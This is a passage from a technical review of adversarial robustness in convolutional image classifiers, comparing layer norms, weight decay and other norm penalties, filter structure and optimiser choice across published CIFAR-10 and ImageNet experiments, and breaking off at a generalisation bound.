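The experiments used four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10: VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF. Each was trained normally and with three kinds of adversarial training. One was PGD training as Madry and colleagues defined it. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a penalty on the difference between the network's scores for a clean image and for its attacked copy. TRADES trains on the clean image and penalises the difference between the predicted probabilities for the clean image and for its attacked copy.

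The robust networks had layer norms comparable to or larger than those of the ordinary networks. The architectures that stood out varied between plots. In the AAAI 2021 version, which uses ℓ∞ induced norms, the increase was clearest in ResNet and SENet. In an earlier version, which uses ℓ1 norms, VGG and SENet stood out under ALP. In the appendix's layer-by-layer comparison, RegNet and SENet were the networks whose robust versions had much larger norms. The evidence for an increase is strongest for SENet, the only architecture that stood out in all three comparisons.

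Batch normalisation makes these norms hard to interpret because a convolution's norm affects the function only in combination with the normalisation that follows it. Liang and Huang compute a convolution's norm from its kernel alone and treat the normalisation as a separate layer, whose norm is the largest ratio of learned scale to standard deviation in any channel. Multiplying the two norms can overstate the norm of the combined layer. Suppose one channel has an absolute weight sum of 4 and a ratio of 0.5, and another has a sum of 1 and a ratio of 3. The separate norms are 4 and 3, and their product is 12, but the combined layer has row sums of 2 and 3, so its norm is 3.

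The learning rate may also have differed between the networks. Liang and Huang used an initial learning rate of 0.01 in their experiment on norm penalties and 0.1 in the norm comparison, and they do not specify whether they retrained the ordinary networks at the higher rate. If they reused the old ones, the higher rate alone would have given the robust networks larger convolution weights. A tenfold increase in the learning rate makes the weight norm about 1.8 times as large under the equilibrium formula for batch normalisation with weight decay, and the gap can be larger without weight decay.

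The networks were robust and their convolutions had large norms, so robustness does not require small convolution weights, whatever made the norms large. But the comparison is weak evidence that adversarial training itself enlarges the norms, and weaker still that larger norms reflect greater use of capacity. A higher learning rate, or the larger gradients of a harder task, could produce the same plots.

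### Penalising the norms of ordinary networks

In their other experiment, Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures without adversarial examples and controlled the norms in three ways: weight decay, singular value clipping, and their own method, norm decay. Singular value clipping caps a convolution's spectral norm by lowering any singular value above a chosen threshold to that threshold. Norm decay adds the layers' ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norms, multiplied by a strength β, to the loss.

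Norm decay acts on few weights at a time. If the largest channel in a layer has an absolute sum of 10 and the next has 9.9, the ℓ∞ penalty shrinks only the first until the second is larger. The penalty's gradient therefore jumps between channels from one step to the next, and Liang and Huang smooth it with a moving average.

At the normal attack strengths of ε = 4/255 and 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every network trained with these methods to about zero. Robustness was therefore measured at ε = 1/255, where differences were visible. The table gives some of the robust accuracies, in per cent.

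| Norm control | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | RegNetX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 34.8 |
| Weight decay, 10⁻⁵ | 60.3 | 40.9 | 34.8 | 31.0 |
| Weight decay, 10⁻² | 56.3 | 28.2 | 23.5 | 23.7 |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 54.1 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 29.0 |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 48.8 | 35.2 | 30.5 | 27.7 |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 31.6 | 28.5 |
| ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻³ | 62.5 | 37.7 | 36.0 | 31.1 |
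| ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻² | 56.5 | 24.5 | 33.6 | 29.2 |
| ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻¹ | 55.8 | 35.9 | 42.3 | 15.6 |

The results in Liang and Huang (2021) are more mixed than the summary on their poster, "Norm-regularization tends to hurt robust accuracy." Of the 64 penalised networks in the main text, 42 were less robust than the unpenalised network with the same architecture and 22 were more robust. All 16 of these networks with the strongest penalties lost robustness, as did every penalised RegNet. The 22 that gained robustness were among the 36 networks with milder penalties in the other three architectures.

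The appendix adds one even stronger setting for each method, and these results fit the pattern even less well. ResNet reached its highest robust accuracy, 44.1%, with singular values clipped at 0.1, the tightest limit. SENet reached its highest, 42.3%, under the strongest ℓ1 norm decay, although its accuracy on clean images fell from 93.1% to 78.0%. The strongest weight decay, 0.1, however, badly damaged the networks, and ResNet's clean accuracy fell to 53.4% and its robust accuracy to 14.5%.

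Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The weakest weight decay raised ResNet's robust accuracy by 3.9 points and lowered RegNet's by 3.8. Assuming batches of 128 images, a common size for CIFAR-10, this penalty alone would shrink the weights by only about 3% over all of training. A change that small seems unlikely to have such large and opposite effects, so differences of up to about four points may mean little. ResNet's losses of 9 to 17 points at the stronger settings are too large to dismiss as chance.

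With a weight decay of 0.01, ResNet's robust accuracy fell by 8.8 points, but its clean accuracy rose from 93.2% to 94.3%. If small weights had left the network with too little capacity, clean accuracy should have fallen too. Liang and Huang suggest that a network with constrained weights may trade flatness around images for accuracy on clean ones. They didn't measure flatness, so this is a conjecture.

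Batch normalisation is another possible explanation. When the penalties shrank the convolutions, the norms of the normalisation layers sometimes exploded, which Liang and Huang interpret as compensation. The channel in the earlier example has an absolute weight sum of 4, a standard deviation of 2 and an effective sum of 3. Dividing its weights by ten reduces the absolute sum to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 0.2. The ratio of scale to standard deviation then rises from 0.75 to 7.5, so the effective sum stays at 3. A penalty that shrinks the weights in this way changes both published norms but not the function. It also raises the effective learning rate, which could change the accuracies even if the penalty does not limit capacity.

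To stop the normalisation layers from compensating for small convolution weights, they repeated norm decay and projected the norms of the normalisation layers to 5 after every step. Under ℓ1 norm decay with β = 0.01, ResNet's clean accuracy then fell from 92.5% to 10.4%, close to chance for ten classes. ResNet could therefore classify well with small convolution weights as long as the normalisation could restore their scale. Accuracy may have collapsed because the remaining functions were too flat to fit the images, or only because the signal became too weak for gradient descent to train the network. Accuracy fell less in the other architectures, from 92.3% to 85.0% for SENet, from 88.1% to 85.8% for VGG, and from 93.7% to 93.3% for RegNet.

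Limiting the norms of both kinds of layer did not make the networks clearly more robust. At the three mildest strengths of ℓ1 norm decay, ResNet's robust accuracy was between 35.9% and 38.0%, close to the 37.0% it had without a penalty. VGG gained the most, reaching 64.9% at β = 10⁻⁴.

### Large layers in a flat network

Liang and Huang proved that large layer norms do not necessarily give a network a large global Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which its output changes anywhere in input space. They also proved that a large global constant does not necessarily mean a large local Lipschitz constant near the images. The expectation that large norms harm robustness depends on both inferences, because a small perturbation could change the network's answer if the local constant were large.

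Their first proposition is that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in every layer and still be constant. Suppose the first layer has the rows (1000, 0) and (0, 0), and the second layer has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1000). The first layer's second output is always zero, and the second layer uses only that output, so the network always outputs zero. Each layer has an induced ℓ∞ norm of 1,000, and the product of the norms is a million, but the network's Lipschitz constant is 0.

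The same thing can happen inside a useful classifier. Two neurons might both compute ReLU(1000x) for some pixel x, and a score might include 1,000 times the first minus 1,000 times the second. The two terms always cancel, so they change no score, but they raise the norms of both layers. The pair does not raise the adversarial training loss, because no attack can exploit it. It can raise the IBP training loss, because IBP bounds each neuron separately and does not account for the cancellation. If x lies between 0 and 0.1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 100, and IBP bounds their combined contribution only between −100,000 and 100,000.

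According to the second proposition, a perfectly robust classifier can have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. The proposition assumes that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so that their boxes of permitted changes never overlap. A continuous function can then give the correct class number throughout every box, and the universal approximation theorem guarantees a network as close to that function as required. According to measurements by Yang and colleagues, which Liang and Huang cite, the CIFAR-10 images satisfy this separation condition for perturbations much larger than those in standard attacks.

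To make the global constant large, they add two regions that no image can reach, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1. In the first region, all values lie between 2 and 3, and in the second, between u and 4, where u is slightly greater than 3. The target function equals −1.1 in the first region and 0.1 in the second. The network may be wrong by up to 0.1 at each point, so it must rise by at least 1 between the nearest corners of the regions. If u is 3.001, the network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000, and moving u closer to 3 increases it without limit. The classifier remains perfectly robust because no permitted perturbation moves an image near the steep part.

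These existence proofs show that a network can have a large norm without being fragile. They do not establish that training produces such networks or how many neurons a perfectly robust one would need.

Liang and Huang also argue that a small global Lipschitz constant can limit what a network can express. For example, the slope of 1/x reaches 4 in absolute value between 0.5 and 1, so no function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 fits it well there. But a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score. If two classes are far enough apart, half the difference between an input's distances to them separates them robustly, and this function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In that case, the limit restricts the margins, which affects the loss, but doesn't prevent correct classification.

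They conclude that enforcing small norms "may be neither necessary nor effective". The propositions support the claim about necessity, but the evidence about effectiveness is narrower. Besides their own penalties, they tested a published network from BCOP, a method that keeps each convolution's spectral norm at most 1. It classified 8.4% of images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, compared with 59.5% for the best defences at the time. But limiting the spectral norm limits how much the output responds to input changes of a given Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ box at 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image contains changes of Euclidean length up to 1.74. SortNet directly limits the response to changes measured in ℓ∞, and its certified accuracy at this radius is higher than that of any ReLU network mentioned earlier. A strict global limit in the right norm can therefore be effective, even though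 robustness doesn't require one.

### What adversarial training constrains

If adversarial training doesn't limit the norms of the layers, it must make the network less sensitive in some other way. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, identified a quantity that it does limit, under certain conditions. Immediately around an image x, each ReLU is either on or off, so the network is linear there. Its matrix is the Jacobian

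$$J(x) = W^{(L)}\,\Phi^{(L-1)}(x)\,W^{(L-1)}\cdots\Phi^{(1)}(x)\,W^{(1)}$$

where each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The data-dependent operator norm is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a perturbation:

$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|J(x)\,v\|_q$$

The ℓp norm measures the input perturbation, and the ℓq norm measures the change in the output. With p = q = ∞, the induced norm of J(x) is its largest absolute row sum. This differs from the product of the layers' norms because it leaves out neurons that are off at the image x and allows weights on different paths to cancel.

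For example, the small network from the section on linear relaxations has first-layer rows (2, 2) and (1, −1) and output h₁ − 2h₂. At the input (0.6, 0.5) both neurons are active, so J is (2, 2) − 2 × (1, −1) = (0, 4). The data-dependent norm is therefore 4, while the product of the layers' ℓ∞ induced norms is 12. In the constant network with weights of 1,000, the data-dependent norm is zero.

The link with adversarial training comes from the way an attack searches for a perturbation. The power method finds the direction that a matrix J stretches most. It starts with any direction v, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result and repeats. For the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), the direction (1, 0) has a stretch of 2.24. One round turns it into the direction (5, 3), with a stretch of 2.77, and the next gives (34, 30), with 2.82. The directions approach (1,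 1), whose stretch of 2.83 is the spectral norm of the matrix.

PGD performs nearly the same calculation. The forward pass multiplies the perturbation by J, and backpropagation multiplies the result by Jᵀ. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the rescaling keeps only the sign of each entry. PGD therefore searches for the perturbation that the network stretches most, and training on it penalises the stretch.

Roth and colleagues proved that the two procedures are exactly equivalent under three conditions. The network must be linear throughout the set of permitted changes to the image. The attack's step size must tend to infinity, so that each step depends only on the latest gradient. The attack must also maximise the distance between the scores for the clean and perturbed images. ALP uses a similar penalty, but standard adversarial training uses cross-entropy, which the theorem does not cover, so the result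 is only a guide to what standard training does.

Their experiments suggest that the guide is good. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, a penalty on the data-dependent spectral norm, and a global penalty on the spectral norm of each layer. They adjusted the two penalties until the penalized networks matched the adversarially trained one on clean images. They then calculated the singular values of the Jacobian up to the last hidden layer at 200 test images and their attacked copies.

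Both adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty strongly reduced the singular values, while the global penalty left them almost as they were after ordinary training. The data-dependent penalty also gave the same robustness as adversarial training, whereas the global one gave little improvement. Most tests used only ten PGD steps for the attack. Roth and colleagues found the same results with more steps, but PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

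They argue that the global penalty failed because it ignores the data. It penalises steepness even in empty parts of the input space, where steepness does no harm. However, their network used batch normalisation, which could have undone the penalty, as in Liang and Huang's experiment, if the penalty acts only on the convolution weights. Repeating the experiment without normalisation would distinguish between the two explanations.

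They also added noise to test images and counted how many neurons stayed in the same on or off state, a measurement that does not depend on the global penalty. Adversarial training made these states much more stable around test images but had no effect around random points in the input space. The network becomes flatter and more linear near the data but stays as irregular as before elsewhere.

Flatness near the data can even require larger weights. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier as almost constant around each class, with sharp transitions between classes. Consider one image at x = −1 with a target score of −1 and another at x = 1 with a target score of 1. A network with two hidden neurons can hold each score constant throughout its box:

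$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x+1-\varepsilon\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-1+\varepsilon\big)\Big]-1$$

Its slope is zero inside the boxes and 1/(1 − ε) between them. The slope between the boxes is 2 at ε = 0.5 and 10 at ε = 0.9, and the ℓ∞ induced norm of the output layer rises from 4 to 20. The larger radius leaves less room for the transition, so the weights have to grow to keep the same worst-case margin. As in Feng and Paudice's linear example, the norm rises even though no more of the network is used. The network has two neurons and one transition in both cases.

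### The shapes of the filters

The shape of a filter reflects capacity use more directly than its norm does. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, collected 71 public robust models from RobustBench, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They compared the 3 × 3 filters in these models, each of which connects one input channel to one output channel, with those of the same architectures after ordinary training. The robust models alone contributed about 616 million filters.

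Gavrikov and Keuper used three measures, none of which changes if all the weights in a layer double. Sparsity is the share of filters whose largest weight is at most 1% of the largest weight in the layer, so these filters contribute almost nothing. Diversity describes how many different patterns the filters combine. To measure it, they decomposed the remaining filters into nine basic patterns and calculated the entropy of the patterns' shares of the variance, using base-10 logarithms. The entropy is 0 if one pattern accounts for all the variance, 0.30 if two patterns share it equally, and 0.95 if all nine do. Orthogonality compares the sets of filters that feed different output channels. It is 1 if all the sets are orthogonal and 0 if they are all parallel, in which case every channel computes the same thing up to scale.

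The robust models had less sparse, more diverse and more orthogonal filters than the ordinary models. A single pattern accounted for 67% of the variance in the ordinary models, while the variance was spread more evenly in the robust ones. The difference was largest in the first convolution and the deepest layers. In the last convolution of a wide residual network, most ordinary filters resembled simple blurs, while the robust filters had more varied structure.

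Filter diversity is better evidence of capacity use than a norm, because a filter near zero or a duplicated channel adds little. It is still indirect evidence, since untrained random filters have the highest possible diversity, so a high value doesn't prove that the filters are useful. The robust models also came from many research groups, and some were trained with extra data, while Gavrikov and Keuper trained the ordinary CIFAR models themselves without any. Differences in data or training settings could explain part of the result.

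The contrast was also much weaker on harder data sets. The divergence between robust and ordinary filters was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet. One possible reason is that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 leaves much of a large network unused, and adversarial training uses some of that spare capacity. The ImageNet models had less spare capacity, with an average of two million 3 × 3 filters compared with about nine million in the CIFAR models. Gavrikov and Keuper favour an explanation of this kind, but they note that the ImageNet models were also less robust, with an average robust accuracy of 30.8% compared with 56.7% on CIFAR-10.

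The first layer was an exception to the general fall in sparsity. In almost all the robust models, many of its filters computed only a weighted sum of the colour channels at one pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that such a filter, followed by a ReLU, acts as a threshold that removes small perturbations, and their pictures of the activations show perturbations disappearing from parts of an image. This may be why Gowal and colleagues, who looked only at the first layer, saw sparse filters after both adversarial and certified training.

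Certified training seems to affect deeper layers differently. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), pictured CIFAR-10 filters look sparser, especially in the second layer, after training with either Wong and colleagues' method or MMR, a penalty that enlarges the linear regions around the images. These are visual judgements of a few filters, but they fit the idea that training with provable bounds leads to simpler connections and training on attacks does not.

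The number of sparse filters is a poor measure of a network's quality. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a small digit classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks developed sparse first-layer filters, while those trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks did not. Networks with sparse filters were often more vulnerable to gradient-free attacks, but the number of these filters was not consistently related to final performance.

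## What weight decay and other norm penalties do to robust networks

In adversarial training, a moderate norm penalty usually raises robust accuracy. If large weights meant that a network was using its capacity well, shrinking them should lower robust accuracy when the rest of the training stays the same. Adding a penalty to robust training tests this idea more directly than Liang and Huang did, because they penalised the norms of networks that had never trained on adversarial images.

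### Penalties inside and outside the loss

Robust training of a linear classifier already contains a norm penalty, because the worst-case margin is exactly the clean margin minus ε‖w‖₁. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, compared this built-in penalty with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty of strength λ. The two losses on an image x with label y are

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(y(w^\top x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w^\top x+b)}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

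In the adversarial loss on the left, ‖w‖₁ is inside the logarithm, so its effect depends on the image's worst-case margin, m. If the clean margin stays fixed, a small increase in ‖w‖₁ raises the loss by εσ(−m) times that increase. With ε = 0.25, this factor is 0.246 when m = −4 but only 0.0045 when m = 4. Adversarial training therefore almost stops penalising the weights once the classifier has large worst-case margins on the training images. In the loss on the right, the factor is λ for every image.

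The outer penalty limits the length of w even when the data are separable, because it never fades. Suppose every image has a margin of 0.5 when ‖w‖₁ = 1, and only the length s of w can change. The loss log(1 + e^(−0.5s)) + λs is lowest at s = 2 ln(0.5/λ − 1), which is 7.8 for λ = 0.01 and 2.8 for λ = 0.1. For λ of 0.25 or more, the best length is zero. The classifier classifies every image the same way at 7.8 and at 2.8, so this change in the norm does not affect its robustness.

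A penalty can make a linear classifier more robust only by changing the direction of w. When the weights are large, images with large margins add almost nothing to the loss, so the direction depends on the few images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. When the weights are small, σ(−m) is close to one half for every image, so all images count about equally. If the two classes are the same size, training then pushes w towards the difference between their mean images.

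Galloway and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that separates the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST. They attacked it with FGSM, which gives the worst-case perturbation for a linear classifier, at ε = 0.25. A published classifier without a penalty had an error of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under attack. When Galloway and colleagues initialised the weights with the difference between the mean images and trained with an ℓ2 penalty, the errors were 4% and 59%. With random initial weights and λ = 3.25, the clean error was again about 4%, and the error under attack was 43% with an ℓ1 penalty and 64% with an ℓ2 penalty. Adversarial training gave a similar clean error and 29% under attack. An ℓ1 penalty with λ = 32 reduced the error under attack to 25%, but they warn that one attack at one radius is weak evidence about a classifier. Setting about 20 well-chosen pixels to white defeated the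 adversarially trained classifier, while the ℓ2-penalised one was reasonably robust to both attacks.

Galloway and colleagues concluded that weight decay is a sounder tool than adversarial training. In deep networks it cannot replace adversarial training, since AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all of Liang and Huang's penalised networks to about zero at 8/255. But the two can work together. Galloway and colleagues trained a small four-layer CIFAR-10 network on PGD images after 50 ordinary epochs, with and without weight decay of 0.001. With decay, accuracy under PGD was usually 3 to 6 points higher at radii below 16/255. At larger radii the network without decay did better, but by then the accuracy of both had fallen to about 15%.

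This network had no batch normalisation, so nothing could restore the scale that weight decay removed. Weight decay also set some first-layer filters to zero, so the more robust network used fewer filters. This is the opposite of what one would expect if robustness came from using more capacity. However, the comparison covers only one small architecture.

### Weight decay during adversarial training

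Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, noticed that researchers used weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, often without treating the choice as important. To measure its effect, they trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, varying only the weight decay. The table gives accuracies in per cent for two 34-layer networks, the second twice as wide as the first.

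| Network | Weight decay | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 48.72 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73 | 49.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97 | 53.26 |

Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added almost six points of robust accuracy in both networks, whereas doubling the width added about one point at most. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Stronger decay also helped other kinds of adversarial training. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased the robust accuracy of TRADES from 50.94% to 53.83%, and two faster methods, FastAT and FreeAT, gained 1.1 and 1.4 points.

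Robust overfitting explains part of the gap. Networks with weak decay learned faster at first, but their robust accuracy on test images also began to fall sooner. That fall cannot explain the whole gap, because Pang and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. They also lowered the learning rate early for the networks with weak decay, just before overfitting set in. These networks then matched the clean accuracy of the network with a decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust.

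More decay is not always better. For a smaller network with some other activation functions, such as ELU and tanh, Pang and colleagues used 0.00005 because 0.0005 gave much worse results. Rice, Wong and Kolter had also varied weight decay in their 2020 study of robust overfitting, from 0.0005 to 5 in factors of ten. Their lowest value was the one Pang and colleagues recommend, so they did not test the weaker settings in the table.

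Pang and colleagues varied the weight decay and compared accuracies but did not compare norms. Their networks use batch normalisation, so stronger decay raises the effective learning rate as well as shrinking the convolution weights. The experiment shows that a norm penalty can help, but not that it helps by shrinking the norm.

### Smaller norms and less memorisation

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, did measure the norms. Their method resets the strength of the decay at every step to

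$$\lambda_t = a\,\frac{\|\nabla L\|_2}{\|w\|_2}$$

where ∇L is the gradient of the adversarial loss, w contains all the network's weights and a is a constant. The decay term in each update is then always a times as long as the gradient. With a = 0.022, for example, it is 2.2% as long. They compared this with ordinary weight decay, for which they tried 17 strengths between 0.00005 and 0.005 and kept the best. The table shows the ℓ2 norm of all the weights and the accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent.

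| Data | Norm, fixed decay | Norm, adaptive | Robust, fixed decay | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.58 | 7.11 | 45.19 | 50.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.32 | 13.41 | 22.53 | 27.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.62 | 15.01 | 16.73 | 19.74 |
| SVHN | 102.11 | 5.39 | 44.16 | 47.10 |
| FashionMNIST | 14.39 | 9.05 | 78.73 | 79.24 |
| Flowers | 19.94 | 13.87 | 32.35 | 39.22 |

The network with the smaller norm was more robust on all six data sets, and on five of them it was also more accurate on clean images. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a larger norm shows better use of capacity. But the size of the reduction in the norm does not predict the size of the gain in robustness. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the norm fell by a factor of 19 and robust accuracy rose by 2.9 points, while on Flowers the norm fell by less than a third and robust accuracy rose by 6.9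 points.

The training losses suggest that the network with larger weights used its capacity to memorise the training set. Ghiasi and colleagues report the sum of the adversarial training loss and the ordinary weight penalty. For CIFAR-100, subtracting the penalty leaves a loss of about 0.01 with fixed decay and about 1.47 with adaptive decay. The fixed-decay network, which had the larger weights, fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but withstood attacks on fewer test images. The larger norm therefore accompanied greater use of capacity in one sense, but it may be a result of the memorising, because near-perfect separation of the training images also makes weights grow.

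An experiment without adversarial training supports the same conclusion. A CIFAR-100 classifier fitted 95.29% of its training images with adaptive decay and 98.57% with fixed decay, but test accuracy differed by no more than 0.02 points. Many of the images that only the fixed-decay network fitted had wrong or doubtful labels.

If overfitting is the problem, adaptive decay should help more as training gets longer. On CIFAR-10, its lead over fixed decay in robust accuracy grew from 1.5 points after 50 epochs to 4.6 after 100, then stayed above 4 points in runs of 200 and 300 epochs. With fixed decay, robust accuracy fell from 48.0% in the shortest run to 44.5% in the longest, even though Ghiasi and colleagues chose the best decay strength for each length. On ImageNet, where their adversarial training did not overfit, adaptive and fixed decay performed comparably.

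Varying the perturbation radius also tests the capacity account. A robust classifier is harder to fit at a larger radius, so if the penalty wasted capacity, it should do more harm there. On CIFAR-10, adaptive decay outperformed fixed decay by 0.5 points at 2/255, 2.3 at 4/255, 4.9 at 8/255 and 3.7 at 16/255. Ghiasi and colleagues do not give the norms of these networks, but the results show no sign that adaptive decay becomes harmful as the task gets harder.

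However, the fixed-decay results are a fairly weak baseline. Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% on CIFAR-10 with fixed decay, a slightly deeper network and a different learning rate schedule, better than the 50.03% reached with adaptive decay. A good schedule can evidently prevent much of the same overfitting.

Batch normalisation complicates these results too. At the equilibrium described earlier, a fixed decay of 0.00089 with a learning rate of 0.1 turns the weights by about 0.013 radians per step. With adaptive decay, each gradient step of length η‖g‖ adds η²‖g‖² to the squared norm, and the decay removes about 2ηa‖g‖‖w‖. The two balance when η‖g‖/‖w‖ = 2a, so the weights turn by 0.044 radians per step, whatever the learning rate. Momentum changes both figures, but adaptive decay probably made the weights turn faster for much of the training. The faster turning could explain some of the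 extra robustness, and the small norm would then be a side effect.

Too strong a penalty over-regularises the network. When Ghiasi and colleagues raised the fixed decay above its best value, robust overfitting disappeared, but the training loss stayed high and robust accuracy fell. We can't tell from the norm alone whether a network is over-regularised. On CIFAR-10, the best fixed decay gave a norm of 35.58 and stronger fixed decay did harm, but a network trained with adaptive decay did better with a norm of 7.11.

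### ℓ1 penalties in certified training

Certified training also penalizes large weights through its loss. For a linear classifier, the interval bound propagation (IBP) bound subtracts exactly ε‖w‖₁ from the margin. In a deeper network whose neurons are all active, it subtracts a sum of products of absolute weights, with one product for each path through the network. As in adversarial training, this penalty weakens on images that already have a large guaranteed margin.

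This may explain why the ℓ1 penalty that Zhang and colleagues added to CROWN-IBP helped much more at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 0.2. At the smaller radius, the network was certifiably robust on almost all its training images, so little of the inner penalty remained. A larger radius leaves more training images with small or negative margins, which keep the inner penalty active.

The gain from the penalty is evidence against large weights being an advantage, at least at small perturbation radii, although early stopping did about as well without a penalty. The evidence is weaker at ε = 0.3 because Jovanović and colleagues tuned their ℓ1 penalty together with other settings.

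An ℓ1 penalty also may not reduce the ℓ∞ induced norm that Zhang and colleagues plot. The penalty adds up the absolute weights in every row, but the norm depends only on the row with the largest sum. Training can lower the penalty by setting many small weights in other rows to zero while leaving that row almost unchanged.

### Optimisers and Lipschitz bounds

The choice of optimiser can change the size of the weights without any explicit penalty. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compares ordinary classifiers trained on seven data sets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp. For each network, they multiplied the Lipschitz constants of the layers to get an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. They measured robustness as the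 average accuracy under random noise and two kinds of small adversarial perturbation. The table shows the results for four of the data sets, with accuracies in per cent.

| Data | Bound: SGD | Adam | RMSProp | Robust: SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.21 | 77.97 | 65.64 | 63.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.81 | 28.70 | 37.75 | 63.21 | 57.71 | 56.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.41 | 41.87 | 41.71 | 55.65 | 45.25 | 47.55 |
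| Caltech101 | 18.53 | 26.20 | 45.84 | 71.42 | 55.03 | 53.16 |

On all seven data sets, SGD gave the lowest bound and the highest robust accuracy, while accuracy on unperturbed images differed little between optimizers. However, the gap between two optimizers' bounds did not reliably predict the gap in their robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was less than 4% above SGD's, but its robust accuracy was ten points lower. On Caltech101, RMSProp's bound was 75% above Adam's, but their robust accuracies were within two points.

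Ma and colleagues explain the difference with a linear regression in which the data never vary in some directions. Suppose every input is a multiple of (2, 1) and the model should output 5 for (2, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent can move the weights only along (2, 1), so it ends at w = (2, 1), with a Euclidean norm of 2.24. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, changes both weights by the same amount at each step and ends near (1.67, 1.67), with a norm of 2.36. Both models output 5 for (2, 1), but the second is more sensitive to perturbations because some of its weight lies in a direction in which the training data never vary.

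The fine, high-frequency patterns in images carry little of the information needed to classify them. When Ma and colleagues added noise to test images in one frequency band at a time, noise in the lowest band affected all the networks about equally. Noise in higher bands did much more damage to networks trained with Adam and RMSProp than to those trained with SGD. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were highly vulnerable to noise in the middle and upper bands, while the SGD networks became insensitive to noise as its frequency rose.

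In this regression, the targets fix the scale of the output, so a larger weight norm than the fit requires only adds sensitivity. A classifier's output has no fixed scale, which is why Galloway and colleagues object to using the Lipschitz constant alone to measure robustness. A fair comparison would divide the constant by the margins, which the table does not do.

The result can coexist with large norms in adversarially trained networks because the two findings compare different things. Ma and colleagues varied the optimiser while keeping the ordinary loss, with weight decay switched off for SGD and Adam. Their loss did not directly limit how steep the network was near the images, so larger layers could easily go with a steeper slope. Adversarial training acts directly on that slope and can leave the layers large. For example, suppose the true class leads by 2 in each of two networks. If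 this lead can fall at a rate of at most 10 near the image in one network and 40 in the other, the first withstands perturbations up to 0.2 and the second up to 0.05. The first is more robust even if the product of its layer norms is 400 and that of the second is 200.

SGD can also have an advantage within adversarial training. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.51% with SGD and momentum, 44.04% with Adam and 42.39% with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The researchers did not compare the networks' weight norms, and they tested Adam and AdamW at only one initial learning rate. However, sign descent beat ordinary gradient descent in Tsilivis and colleagues' experiment on the digits 2 and 7.

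## Weight norms as a measure of complexity in learning theory

Learning theory connects larger weight norms with greater capacity, although in the previous section the networks with smaller weights were usually more robust. A generalisation bound limits how far a network's test error can exceed its training error, and many such bounds rise with the weight norms.

Older bounds depended on the number of ways an architecture can label a set of images. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) point out in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* that this approach fails for modern networks, which can fit any labels, including random ones. Norms are more informative because they can differ between two networks with the same architecture.

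### The spectrally normalised margin bound

The bound of Bartlett and colleagues applies to a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and n training images. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of these images, the following holds for every γ > 0:

$$\Pr[\text{test error}] \;\le\; \hat e_\gamma + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R}{\gamma\, n}\,\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

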